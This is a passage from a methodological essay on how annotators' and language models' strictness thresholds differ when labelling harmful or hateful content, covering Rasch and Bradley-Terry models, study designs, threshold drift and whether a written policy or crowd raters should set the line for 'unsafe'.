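Both sets of steps average 0, so a many-facet model would estimate that U and V are about equally strict. But U avoids the ends of the scale and V doesn't, so V is stricter if a developer counts ratings of 4 and above as unsafe, and U is stricter if the developer counts ratings of 2 and above.

### Ten questions about 50,070 comments

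Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used the many-facet model to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered ten questions about each comment they judged. The questions ranged from the comment's sentiment to whether it dehumanized a group or supported violence or genocide. The model combined the answers into one score per comment, running from supportive to genocidal speech, and estimated how strict each worker was.

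The researchers predicted how hateful each comment was and whether it concerned an identity group, then oversampled probable hate speech and probable supportive comments. Each annotator judged 26 comments. Twenty were new, in groups of four that spanned the range of predicted hatefulness, and each group went to four annotators. The other six came from a reference set and covered six levels of hatefulness. According to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), this set has 70 comments, each with more than 200 annotations.

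This design links all the annotators through chains of shared comments, so the strictness of any two can be compared even if they rated no comment in common. No annotator saw only mild comments or only vile ones.

The estimates of annotators' strictness had a reliability of 94%, meaning that 94% of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences in strictness and the rest was estimation error. This figure doesn't measure agreement between annotators. Kennedy and colleagues want each annotator to be consistent, but they argue that agreement isn't essential, because two annotators with very different thresholds should give different answers about the same comment. They also trained a language model to predict the annotators' answers and gave it each annotator's estimated strictness, so that it could adjust for how strict a comment's annotator was.

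The 94% is probably too high. Each annotator gave about 260 answers, which the model treats as separate pieces of evidence. But someone who misreads a joke as a threat will get several of the ten questions wrong at once. Answers to the questions on violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, and those on insult and respect at 0.89. (Much of that correlation simply reflects how hateful the comments were, which the model does allow for.)

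Mignemi and colleagues' extended model has a term for this, a rater's bias toward one subject across all the questions. It corresponds to $d_{ij}$ in the earlier notation, the rater's personal view of a response. Asking ten questions about the same response helps separate that view from random error, but it can't show whether the view will last, since a momentary misreading also affects all ten answers.

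The corpus also doesn't show that annotators share an ordering. The researchers removed annotators who seemed to give poor labels, judging this partly by how well each annotator fit the model. An annotator with a sincere but unusual ordering would also fit badly, and removing such people makes a common scale appear to fit annotators better than it does.

### Eighteen veterinary annotators

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) fitted the partial credit model to ratings of harm. They split AI-written answers to veterinary questions into 4,986 claims. Six practicing vets and 12 students or recent graduates rated how much harm could follow if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Three annotators rated each claim, which works out to about 830 claims per annotator. Agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of about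 0.46).

Kartáč and colleagues report that the annotators were mostly close in their "sensitivity" to harm, although their thresholds differed substantially. Sensitivity seems to mean an annotator's overall strictness. The result can't be a finding of equal discrimination, because the partial credit model assumes that from the start. If sensitivity does mean strictness, the annotators mostly resembled U and V, who are equally strict on average but space their steps differently. A single strictness value for each annotator would have missed most of the differences between them.

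The researchers conclude that the annotators differed systematically, and they combine the ratings with the model instead of simple averages. Their figures suggest that correcting for thresholds didn't remove much of the disagreement. The alpha of 0.46, calculated without the correction, is roughly the reliability of a single rating. With the correction, the claims' harm scores, each based on three ratings, had a reliability of 0.76, which corresponds to about 0.51 for a single rating. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different methods, but if thresholds had caused most of the disagreement, correcting for them should have raised reliability much more.

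The rest could be random error or disagreement among annotators about which claims are more dangerous. By contrast, the annotators' positions had a reliability of 0.99. Researchers can therefore estimate raters' thresholds very precisely without knowing why the raters disagree.

### Combining comparisons with labels

A joint model uses comparisons and labels to estimate the same severities. It keeps the binary model for labels and adds one number, $b$, to the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons:

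$$P(j \text{ calls } i \text{ worse than } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(s_i - s_k)}}$$

The parameter $b$ measures how sharply raters distinguish responses when comparing them, which can differ from how sharply they distinguish them when labeling. Researchers choose the severities, thresholds and discriminations that make all the observed comparisons and labels most probable.

Only the model for labels contains $t_j$, so only labels provide direct information about the thresholds. Comparisons help indirectly by making the severity estimates more precise. This matters most for responses that nearly everyone flags or nearly everyone passes, because labels hardly distinguish such responses from one another.

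The cost model that Ji, Hong and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF already learns from both harm comparisons and safety labels, but it uses zero as the threshold for every annotator. A similar model could estimate a threshold for each annotator if the data recorded who gave each label.

The joint model assumes that people use the same idea of harm when comparing responses as when labeling them. Researchers can check this by estimating severities from comparisons alone and using them to predict labels. If there is plenty of both kinds of data and these severities still predict labels worse than severities estimated from other labels, people are probably using a different idea of harm in each task.

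### What the data must contain

Thresholds, like scores from comparisons, need a fixed zero. Within one study, setting the average severity to zero is enough. Comparing thresholds across studies requires some of the same responses in both. Sachdeva and Boudol, for example, place language models on the hate-speech scale by keeping the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human annotators, and estimating only the models' strictness and use of the scale. The same method would work for any new rater who judged those comments.

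Raters must also label some of the same responses. If one team labels the first half of a dataset, another labels the second half, and the first team flags more, its responses may be more harmful or its raters may be stricter. Adding 1 to the severity of every response in the first half and to the first team's thresholds doesn't change the model's predictions, so collecting more labels this way won't show which explanation is right.

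Collecting labels in batches, a common practice, runs this risk. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, in which the same raters labeled all 20 comments in a batch. Such batches are linked only if some raters label more than one. If none do, researchers can assign comments to batches at random and assume that the batches are equally toxic on average, though with only 20 comments each, the averages will often differ by chance.

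Finally, each rater needs enough labels near their threshold. When the severities are known, the standard error of a rater's threshold is approximately

$$\frac{1}{a_j \sqrt{\sum_i p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the rater flags response $i$. The product $p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$ is largest, at 0.25, when the response is right at the threshold. Three logits away it is about 0.045. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred labels at the threshold give a standard error of 0.20, and a hundred labels three logits away give 0.47. A rater who flags nothing could have any threshold from the top of the set upward.

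If the two raters who flag 80% and 40% of responses each label 100 responses, the 95% interval for the gap of 1.79 between their thresholds runs from about 1.2 to 2.4. With 20 labels each, it runs from about 0.4 to 3.2, which shows little more than that the second rater is more lenient. Estimating discrimination as well requires even more data, including responses at several levels of severity, because a single flag rate can't determine two quantities.

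### Locating a threshold by bisection

Researchers can get labels near each rater's threshold without asking for many labels. They first use comparisons to rank 1,000 responses from least to most harmful. Each rater then labels the middle response. If the rater calls it unsafe, their threshold must be lower, so they next label the middle response of the less harmful half. If they call it safe, they next label the middle response of the more harmful half. Each label halves the remaining range. A threshold can fall in 1,001 places (between two neighboring responses, or beyond either end), and ten labels can distinguish 1,024 places, so ten error-free labels are enough.

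Most of the judgments go into ranking the responses. Putting 1,000 responses in order takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. But researchers only have to rank them once, and many people can share the work. For 100 raters, the total would be around 9,500 judgments, compared with 100,000 if every rater labeled every response.

Raters make errors, and one early error permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time. A more reliable version has the rater label five neighboring responses at each stage and follows the majority, for a total of 50 labels. Another fits the binary model after every label and next shows the rater the response closest to the current threshold estimate, so later labels can correct earlier ones.

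Bisection also assumes that the rater agrees with the ranking. If R from the first example were labeling by bisection on P's ranking, R would label C safe and then D unsafe, which would put R's threshold between C and D. That threshold implies that R calls A and B safe, but R calls both unsafe. Researchers should therefore have each rater label some responses far from the estimated threshold. If a rater repeatedly labels responses far below it unsafe or responses far above it safe, a threshold isn't enough to describe that rater's judgments.

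### Testing the two views on held-out labels

Researchers can test the two views of disagreement by fitting increasingly complex models to some of the labels and predicting the rest. They should withhold individual labels at random, so that every rater and every response still appears in the fitting data. The usual score is the average log probability that a model gave to the withheld labels.

| Model | What determines the label | What better predictions would suggest |
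|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | $s_i - t_j$ | Compared with one threshold for all, that raters differ in strictness |
| Discrimination added | $a_j(s_i - t_j)$ | Some raters follow the common ordering more closely than others |
| Topics added | $a_j(s_i - t_j - u_{jg})$ | Some raters are stricter on certain topics than their general strictness predicts |

The term $u_{jg}$, a rater-by-topic interaction, is how much more lenient rater $j$ is on topic $g$ than in general. If the model with only thresholds predicts as well as the others, that supports the view that raters share an ordering. With enough data, however, a more complex model can predict better because of effects too small to matter, so researchers should report the size of the gain.

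Topic effects are hard to estimate one by one. In DICES-350, a rater who labels 350 conversations on ten topics has only about 35 labels per topic, many of them for conversations far from the threshold. Mignemi and colleagues face a similar problem with a rater's biases toward individual subjects. They assume that these biases are normally distributed around zero and estimate how widely each rater's biases are spread. The same approach would work for topics, where the two views disagree about how large the spread is.

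Raters may also differ in ways that a list of topics doesn't capture. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts annotators of racist text into clusters based on their labels. Each cluster has its own scale of severity, and each annotator within it has a discrimination parameter and thresholds. It would support a shared ordering if nearly all annotators fell into one cluster, and count against one if there were several large clusters that ranked the texts differently.

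Researchers often look for raters who don't fit the model instead of comparing models. They take the difference between each label and its predicted probability, divide it by the standard deviation the model predicts, and average the squares for each rater. A value near 1 is normal, and a high value means the rater's labels are less predictable than the model implies. The 18 veterinary annotators all scored between 0.7 and 1.3 on statistics of this kind, which Kartáč and colleagues take as evidence that the differences between them were systematic.

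These statistics can identify one odd rater among many ordinary ones, but they can't show that the raters share an ordering. Suppose the raters' orderings are all unrelated. With enough raters, the model's severity estimates will be about equal for all the responses, and a rater who flags 30% of them will have a predicted 30% chance of flagging any one. The average squared difference is then 0.3 × 0.7, exactly the value the model predicts, so every rater scores 1. Only the reliability of the severities would show the problem, by being close to zero. The veterinary claims' reliability of 0.76 rules out anything so extreme, but the raters could still disagree a fair amount about order.

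A model can also fit well overall and badly in one area. Cong and colleagues had 17 language models rate 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, and fitted a many-facet model to the ratings. The differences between actual and predicted ratings had a standard deviation of 1.03 after scaling, very near the ideal of 1. But ratings were much less predictable for consistency with the source article, where 74.7% of cases were above the overall median for unpredictability, than for coherence, where 34.8% were. The researchers averaged the sizes of the differences and ignored their direction. Keeping the direction and averaging the differences for each rater and topic is a better way to find a rater who is strict on one topic.

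### Correcting results, and how many raters it takes

Differences in strictness can change the results of an evaluation. If the two raters who flag 80% and 40% of equally severe responses each rate only one of two equally safe chat systems, the first rater's system will look twice as unsafe as the second's. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of an AI system's output from the strictness of its raters. If both raters also label some of the same responses, such a model can estimate the gap of 1.79 logits between them and remove it.

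Correction depends on knowing the raters' thresholds. Researchers who simply average the labels need enough raters for strict and lenient ones to balance out, and adding responses is no substitute. If $K$ raters all label the same $N$ responses, the raters contribute roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

to the variance of the average flag rate. Here $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between raters in how often they flag, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance due to error in single labels. More responses reduce only the second term, because a strict rater is strict on the new responses too.

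Pandita and colleagues measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings. They simulated one AI model whose ratings came from the same pool as the human reference and another with a fixed share of its ratings changed at random, then checked how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. With DICES-350, they either kept the same raters across all conversations or drew new raters for each one. Drawing new raters treats one person's labels as unrelated, as earlier studies of this question did.

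When 20% of the ratings were changed, comparing average errors in the distribution of ratings required 2,500 ratings with the same raters throughout, but only 1,000 with new raters each time. Comparing majority votes required 25,000 ratings with new raters, and even 50,000 weren't enough with the same raters. On the toxicity dataset, with 30% of the ratings changed, the number needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 to 2,500 when the resampling accounted for the batches. Pandita and colleagues recommend that builders of such datasets seriously consider using more than the three to five raters per response that are common now.

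They were asking how to distinguish two AI models, which is a different task from estimating each rater's threshold. Adding raters improves an average even if each gives few labels, but estimating a threshold requires a reasonable number of labels from the same person. In the DICES simulation that changed 30% of the ratings and kept the same raters throughout, 1,000 ratings were enough to compare average errors, with 100 raters each judging 10 conversations. Bisection would use the same number of labels to locate a threshold for each of 100 raters, provided they made no errors and agreed on the ranking.

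## Whether a rater's threshold stays the same across topics, instructions and time

The models so far mostly treat a rater's threshold as fixed. But a rater may be strict about self-harm and lenient about insults, or become stricter when the instructions change or clearly harmful responses become rare. A threshold that varies by topic also makes the two views harder to tell apart, because it can look just like a different ordering of responses by harm.

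### When a topic threshold looks like an ordering

Suppose a response about self-harm has a severity of 2 and an insult has a severity of 2.5. Two raters judge each response by how far it passes their threshold for that topic:

| Rater | Threshold for self-harm | Threshold for insults | Self-harm response | Insult | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 3 | 1 above | 0.5 below | Self-harm |
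| T | 2 | 2 | at the threshold | 0.5 above | Insult |

Both raters have an average threshold of 2, so neither is stricter overall. Within each topic, insults or self-harm, they would also rank responses in the same order. They disagree only when they compare an insult with a self-harm response.

In the earlier notation, rater $j$'s threshold for topic $g$ is the general threshold $t_j$ plus the topic term $u_{jg}$. If the rater compares response $i$ on topic $g$ with response $k$ on topic $h$, the difference is

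$$(s_i - t_j - u_{jg}) - (s_k - t_j - u_{jh}) = s_i - s_k - (u_{jg} - u_{jh})$$

The general threshold $t_j$ still cancels, but the topic terms cancel only if both responses are on the same topic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, S would call the self-harm response worse 82% of the time, and T 38% of the time.

S may have a low threshold for self-harm, or S may think self-harm is more harmful than T does. We can't tell which from the labels. A rater says "unsafe" when $s_i + e_{ij} > t_j + u_{jg}$, and moving $u_{jg}$ to the left side turns a topic threshold into a personal view of severity but leaves every prediction the same.

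Comparisons across topics help, up to a point. Let $\lambda$ be the extent to which topic thresholds carry over into comparisons:

$$P(j \text{ calls } i \text{ worse than } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b[s_i - s_k - \lambda(u_{jg} - u_{jh})]}}$$

We can estimate the topic terms from labels, then estimate $\lambda$ from comparisons across topics. If $\lambda$ is 0, S and T both tend to call the insult worse and their topic thresholds affect only their labels, which would support a shared ordering. If $\lambda$ is 1, they disagree in comparisons as much as their labels suggest. They may then have different ideas of harm, or they may share one but judge each response relative to their own threshold for its topic. Both explanations give the same probability for every label and comparison, so more data of either kind won't show which is correct.

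An experiment might show whether raters rely on their thresholds when they compare two responses. Researchers could pay raters extra for catching self-harm responses, which should lower their thresholds for self-harm without changing how harmful they think it is. If their comparisons shifted along with their labels, that would suggest they do rely on their thresholds.

Researchers also can't tell from labels alone that the insult is 0.5 worse than the self-harm response. If the severity of every self-harm response and every rater's threshold for self-harm shifted by the same amount, the predicted labels would stay the same. Researchers can set the average of $u_{jg}$ across raters to zero for each topic, but this only makes the average rater's view the common scale.

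S and T are still easier to reconcile than raters who disagree about the order of responses on a single topic, because a developer can reproduce either rater's labels by setting a separate threshold for each topic.

### Nine language models and 5,990 comments

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for effects of this kind in language models. They had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus about 5,990 comments. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the models' answers alone. The resulting scores ranked the comments much as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

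This is good evidence that people and models broadly agree on which comments are more hateful. But the corpus ranges from supportive to genocidal speech, and pairs that are easy to order raise any rank correlation. The figure also compares the nine models as a group with people as a group, so it doesn't show how closely any one model's ordering matches any one person's.

To compare thresholds, Sachdeva and Boudol used the 70 reference comments to place the models on the human scale. All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human annotator. Their thresholds ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52).

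In this paper, as in other hate-speech research, a higher "severity" means that a rater is more lenient. But in one caption, a model is called "stricter" when its threshold rises, even though a higher threshold makes it more lenient in the usual sense.

No model's threshold was the same for every question. All nine models were more likely to rate a comment as hate speech than their general thresholds predicted, and they were generally less likely to rate it as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. About 88% of both humans and models rated one comment about violence against disabled people as violent, but 75% of the humans rated it as genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. The genocide question asked whether the comment called for deliberately killing a large group of people, and Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret such questions more literally than humans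 do. If so, the models may have applied the same threshold for harm as the humans but answered a narrower question.

Thresholds also varied with the group that a comment targeted. All nine models were stricter about comments targeting Muslims than their general thresholds predicted, and most were stricter about comments targeting Jewish people. The models were generally more lenient about comments targeting gay people. The more capable models were generally more lenient about comments targeting Black people, while the less capable ones were generally stricter. The shift in threshold differed significantly from zero for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, although with this many ratings even small shifts can be significant.

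The comments' scores come from human annotators, so "stricter about Muslims" means stricter than those scores imply. When all nine models deviate in the same direction, the annotators may have been unusually lenient about those comments. Either way, the models rank comments about Muslims higher relative to comments about gay people than the annotators did. S and T show the same pattern, and the correlation of 0.916 suggests that this difference rarely reverses the order of comments that are far apart on the scale.

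### Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

People's strictness can vary just as much between questions. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. The reviewers judged how well the agent worked, not how harmful it was, on nine aspects such as delays, audio quality and conversation structure. They also flagged critical failures, such as a lost connection.

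Two reviewers, A and B, did most of the work from May onward. They scored different recordings from the same batches, so the researchers could compare their averages:

| What they judged | B compared with A |
|---|---|
| Delays | 1.40 standard deviations stricter |
| All nine aspects combined | 0.79 standard deviations stricter |
| Conversation structure | 0.13 standard deviations stricter |
| Critical failures | flagged 2.2 percentage points fewer recordings |

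No single correction would make these reviewers comparable. Adding 0.79 standard deviations to all of B's scores would leave B 0.61 too strict on delays and make B 0.66 too lenient on structure. It also wouldn't correct the difference on critical failures, where B was already the more lenient reviewer. So a rater who gives harsh graded ratings may still be reluctant to apply the most important absolute label.

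The two reviewers scored audio-video synchronization similarly, and synchronization failures made up 73% of all critical failures. The reviewers therefore probably disagreed about how bad such a fault must be to count as critical.

Zhang and Esposito found that the reviewers differed most when judging a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly differed when recording an event, such as whether the video froze. A developer could therefore try to reduce differences in strictness by asking raters about specific events, such as whether a response names a dose. But the study covered two people at one firm, and because they scored different recordings, it can't show whether they would have ranked the same recordings in the same order.

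### What written criteria change

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct raters. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, researchers ask raters to apply one written standard, whatever they personally think. Differences in threshold are findings in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation they are errors made by the raters or by whoever wrote the guidelines.

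To test the effect of instructions, one study randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

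This was a demanding test because the researchers chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Detailed guidelines still removed most of the disagreement. The short definition didn't reduce disagreement at all, and the group that received it disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions.

Agreement and kappa together determine the overall split between the two labels. The split was about 20% to 80% in the opinion group and about 17% to 83% in the group with detailed guidelines. If "hateful" was the less common label in both groups, the guidelines hardly changed how often people used it and mainly got them to use it for the same posts.

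Thresholds alone could explain the opinion group's disagreement only if the raters' flag rates varied widely. If raters share an ordering and make no errors, two of them disagree only about the posts between their thresholds, so the share of posts they disagree about equals the difference between their flag rates. The average disagreement was 26%, so their flag rates would have to differ by an average of 26 percentage points, even though the overall rate was only about 20%. That could happen if twelve of the twenty raters flagged nothing and the other eight flagged half the posts. If flag rates varied less than this, the remaining disagreement came from random error or different orderings. Röttger and colleagues have released the labels, so anyone can check by counting each rater's flags.

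Guidelines can change how people rank posts as well as set a common threshold. The short definition counts a post as hate speech only if it is abusive and targets a protected group. Someone who finds a vicious attack on a politician more hateful than a mild slur has to drop that ranking to follow the definition. High agreement under guidelines therefore doesn't show that people ranked posts the same way beforehand. To test that, researchers would need to have the same people compare posts before and after reading the guidelines.

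A simpler step would be to record the reasons for labels. As *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, annotators usually don't note which guideline they relied on. If they did, researchers could tell whether two annotators who disagreed had applied different rules or the same rule with different thresholds.

### How language models respond to instructions

Language models don't reliably change their judgments when the criterion changes. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts under three criteria: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and whether the text contained usable instructions for causing harm. When the criteria for intent and for usable instructions called for different labels, the models often gave the same label under both.

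The models also tended to be too strict about wording and too lenient about the other two criteria. On one set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the violations under the wording criterion, at the cost of many false alarms, but only 25% of the violations under the intent criterion. A developer who rewrites a grader's instructions may therefore get much the same ordering as before, with a different amount of error. (The correct labels came from another language model's scores and fixed cutoffs, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in those labels.)

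The order of the questions can also change a model's threshold. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions about hate speech, so that genocide came first, most models became less likely to flag. The change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models. It was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half. Its threshold rose from −0.76 to about −0.15 logits, roughly level with GPT-5.4's, which was the highest of the nine when the questions were in their original order.

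Asking one question at a time mattered less for most models, but it made MiniMax M2.5 stricter by 0.63 logits. A model's threshold therefore depends partly on the prompt, and researchers should estimate it with the exact prompt they plan to use.

### Labeling facts and labeling violations

A developer could try to avoid raters' thresholds by asking raters only for facts, such as whether a response names a drug and a dose, and then applying the policy to their answers.

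Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label things differently when they answer a factual question than when they judge whether something breaks a rule. Models trained on factual labels reach significantly different judgments from models trained on people's judgments of violations, and this difference can affect a model's performance more than the size of its training set does. In an announcement from MIT IMES, a medical engineering institute, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi said people would label features differently if they knew a judgment depended on those features.

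A rater's threshold may not be a fixed trait. The same person may need either more or less evidence to say "this response names a dose" when that answer will get the response blocked. Factual labels may still be the better choice for a developer who wants to apply a written policy consistently, but they are a poor substitute for asking people what they would forbid.

### Nine reference photographs

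Researchers can show raters examples of a standard instead of describing it in words. In the 2016 studies of plus disease, experts ranked images of infants' eyes similarly but disagreed about diagnoses. To give doctors a common scale, Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues (2024), in *P Score*, chose nine photographs of blood vessels, from normal (P1) to most severe (P9), with the help of 34 members of an international committee.

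Thirty specialists then graded 150 other images in two ways, a week apart. One way was to classify each image as no plus, preplus or plus, and the other was to pick the closest reference photograph. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation on which 1 is perfect, was 0.67 with the usual categories and 0.75 with the photographs.

The photographs work like the modulus that jurors lack. A doctor no longer has to decide alone how twisted a vessel must be to count as preplus, because every doctor compares the image with the same nine photographs. The improvement was modest, and the photographs may not account for all of it. A nine-step scale records finer differences than a three-step one, which can by itself raise an intraclass correlation. Having doctors grade on nine numbered steps without photographs would show how much the photographs add. Half of the specialists also belonged to the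 committee that helped choose the photographs.

According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024), doctors still agreed less about images in the middle of the scale (P4 to P6) than about those at either end. Picking the closest photograph is a form of comparison, so private thresholds for preplus and plus should play little part. The doctors must have judged the middle images inconsistently or seen their severity differently from one another.

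The photographs also don't show when to treat. Images that most graders called preplus had an average score of 4.8, and images that most called plus had an average of 7.4, but Binenbaum and colleagues say the score isn't yet meant to replace the diagnosis in treatment decisions. A developer could build a similar set of reference responses for harm. It would help raters use the scale in the same way, but someone would still have to decide which point on the scale counts as unsafe.

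### When clear cases become rare

A rater's threshold can also drift while the instructions stay the same. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had people sort a long series of items and gradually made one kind rarer. People began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests unethical as unethical requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

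The result about unethical requests is the closest to judging AI responses, and it suggests that raters could become stricter as a chat system becomes safer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. Raters flag all the clearly harmful responses and a quarter of the borderline ones, for an unsafe rate of 25%. The developer then reduces the clearly harmful responses to 20:

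| Raters' thresholds afterwards | Borderline responses flagged | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25% | 7% |
| Lower | 60% | 14% |
| Higher | 10% | 4% |

With lower thresholds, the developer sees much less of the improvement than there was. With higher thresholds, the developer sees too much.

Thresholds can move in either direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage or cancer in scans. In these searches, people usually become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer. In some experiments, the share of targets they missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40%.

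Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who reproduced Levari's effect when they didn't tell people whether their answers were right, and found the opposite effect when they did. Other studies support this only in part. Without feedback, people classifying skin lesions showed only a weak version of Levari's effect, and neither novices nor experts looking for cancerous blood cells shifted significantly. With feedback, both the novices and the experts became slower to report a cancerous cell.

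Levari's effect therefore occurs in some tasks but may not occur in all of them. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change* lists the 2018 study as a candidate for replication. For raters of AI responses, the direction in which thresholds drift may depend on whether the developer gives them feedback. Raters who never learn whether their labels were right resemble the people in Levari's experiments, while those who are regularly told how their labels compare with an expert's may drift the other way.

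In visual search, the rarity of targets mainly changes where people set their threshold and has much less effect on how well they distinguish targets from non-targets. This fits the threshold view, since a rater's threshold can move while their ordering stays the same. A low or high threshold may also reflect what a rater has recently seen more than a lasting attitude to harm. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that the effects of rarity and feedback persist from one block of images to the next. Researchers who compare raters' thresholds should therefore give them similar mixes of responses, in random order.

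### Drift that all raters share

If raters all see the same mix of responses, their thresholds may drift together. They would still agree with one another as much as before, so a steady kappa is not evidence that their thresholds have stayed the same.

Having several raters judge every batch helps correct for some changes, such as a new rater joining. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the AI interviewer's raw scores hardly rose between March and August, because reviewer B joined in May and gave lower scores than reviewer A. After the researchers corrected for this difference, the scores showed a rise of about 0.10 standard deviations a month. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, with no trend.

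However, if A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, the scores would have looked the same as if the interviewer had improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume it didn't happen. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help if they also became more lenient.

Developers can check whether raters' thresholds have changed over time by mixing responses from the first month into later batches without telling raters which ones they are. If raters now flag more of these responses than they did originally, their thresholds have fallen. Some raters may remember their earlier labels and repeat them, which would hide part of the change.

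Developers can also have raters compare new responses with old ones on the same topic. A rater's threshold doesn't affect these comparisons, even if it has drifted. If raters usually judge the old response more harmful but flag new responses as often as they once flagged the old ones, the system has become safer and the raters have become stricter.

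## Whose threshold should decide what counts as unsafe

The threshold a developer should use depends partly on why raters' thresholds differ. Some differences come from misunderstandings and others from disagreements about values, so measuring every rater's threshold isn't enough to decide which one to use.

### Reading a word and weighing errors

Raters may understand the word "unsafe" differently. One may apply it to anything that could upset a reader, and another only to responses that could get someone injured. Or they may understand the word alike but weigh mistakes differently. Suppose a rater thinks a response has a chance $p$ of causing harm, and considers a missed harm $c$ times as bad as a needless refusal. Passing the response then has an expected cost of $pc$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $1 - p$. The rater should flag it when

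$$pc > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

A rater who weighs a missed harm nine times as heavily as a needless refusal should flag a response once the chance of harm reaches 10%. If the rater weighs them equally, the threshold should be 50%. In the signal detection example, the first invented labeler acted as if this ratio, $c$, were 14.4 and so flagged posts with at least about a 6% chance of a violation. The second acted as if $c$ were 2.6, which put the threshold at about 28%.

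A developer can correct raters who misread "unsafe". Those who counted hurt feelings have no reason to defend their old labels once they know the word means a risk of injury. But no definition can show that a rater is wrong to fear a missed suicide risk more than a needless refusal. How much weight each error should get also depends on who uses the system, since a refusal to answer a question about lethal doses is a bigger problem for a nurse than for a curious teenager.

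Labels alone don't show which kind of difference separates two raters, because both kinds change how often a rater says "unsafe". Researchers could ask raters how likely each response is to cause a specific injury. If two raters both answer 20% and only one flags the response, they probably weigh errors differently. Researchers could also give raters a definition and see whether they still disagree. In the hate-speech experiment with 60 people, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so misreadings may have caused much of it. However, people can follow a guideline without sharing the values behind it.

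### Letting a written policy fix the line

A company can write a policy and treat every label that departs from it as an error, which is the prescriptive approach to annotation. The same threshold then applies to all users, and the company can adapt it to the law and explain its decisions.

The people who write such policies are often stricter than the public. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared expert and crowd labels for the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES-350. Trust-and-safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, called 50% of the conversations unsafe, while the 104 crowd raters, by majority vote, called 24% unsafe.

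These experts supplied the "gold" labels discussed earlier. Most of the gap looks like a difference in strictness, because the experts also flagged most of the conversations that the crowd flagged. The crowd flagged and the experts passed only 4% of the 350 conversations, compared with the 12% expected by chance, which gives an $H$ of 0.67.

The reasons for the labels fit this explanation less well. Experts and crowd raters cited violations of company-specific policy at similar rates, but the correlation between their labels for this reason was only 0.39. Different strictness can't explain a low correlation when the rates are similar, so the two groups must have cited this reason for different conversations. In one example, a user celebrated the Fourth of July with fireworks and the chatbot joined in, and the experts flagged the conversation because fireworks are regulated goods. A crowd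 rater who hadn't read the policy could hardly guess that, however carefully they thought about harm.

The main objection to a written policy is that it applies its writers' values to everyone. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) argues that experts know how to apply a company's policy but can't know what every group of users experiences. It suggests combining expert labels on policy with crowd labels on more general or group-specific ideas of safety, and gives sexism as an example of a subject where the crowd has valuable experience.

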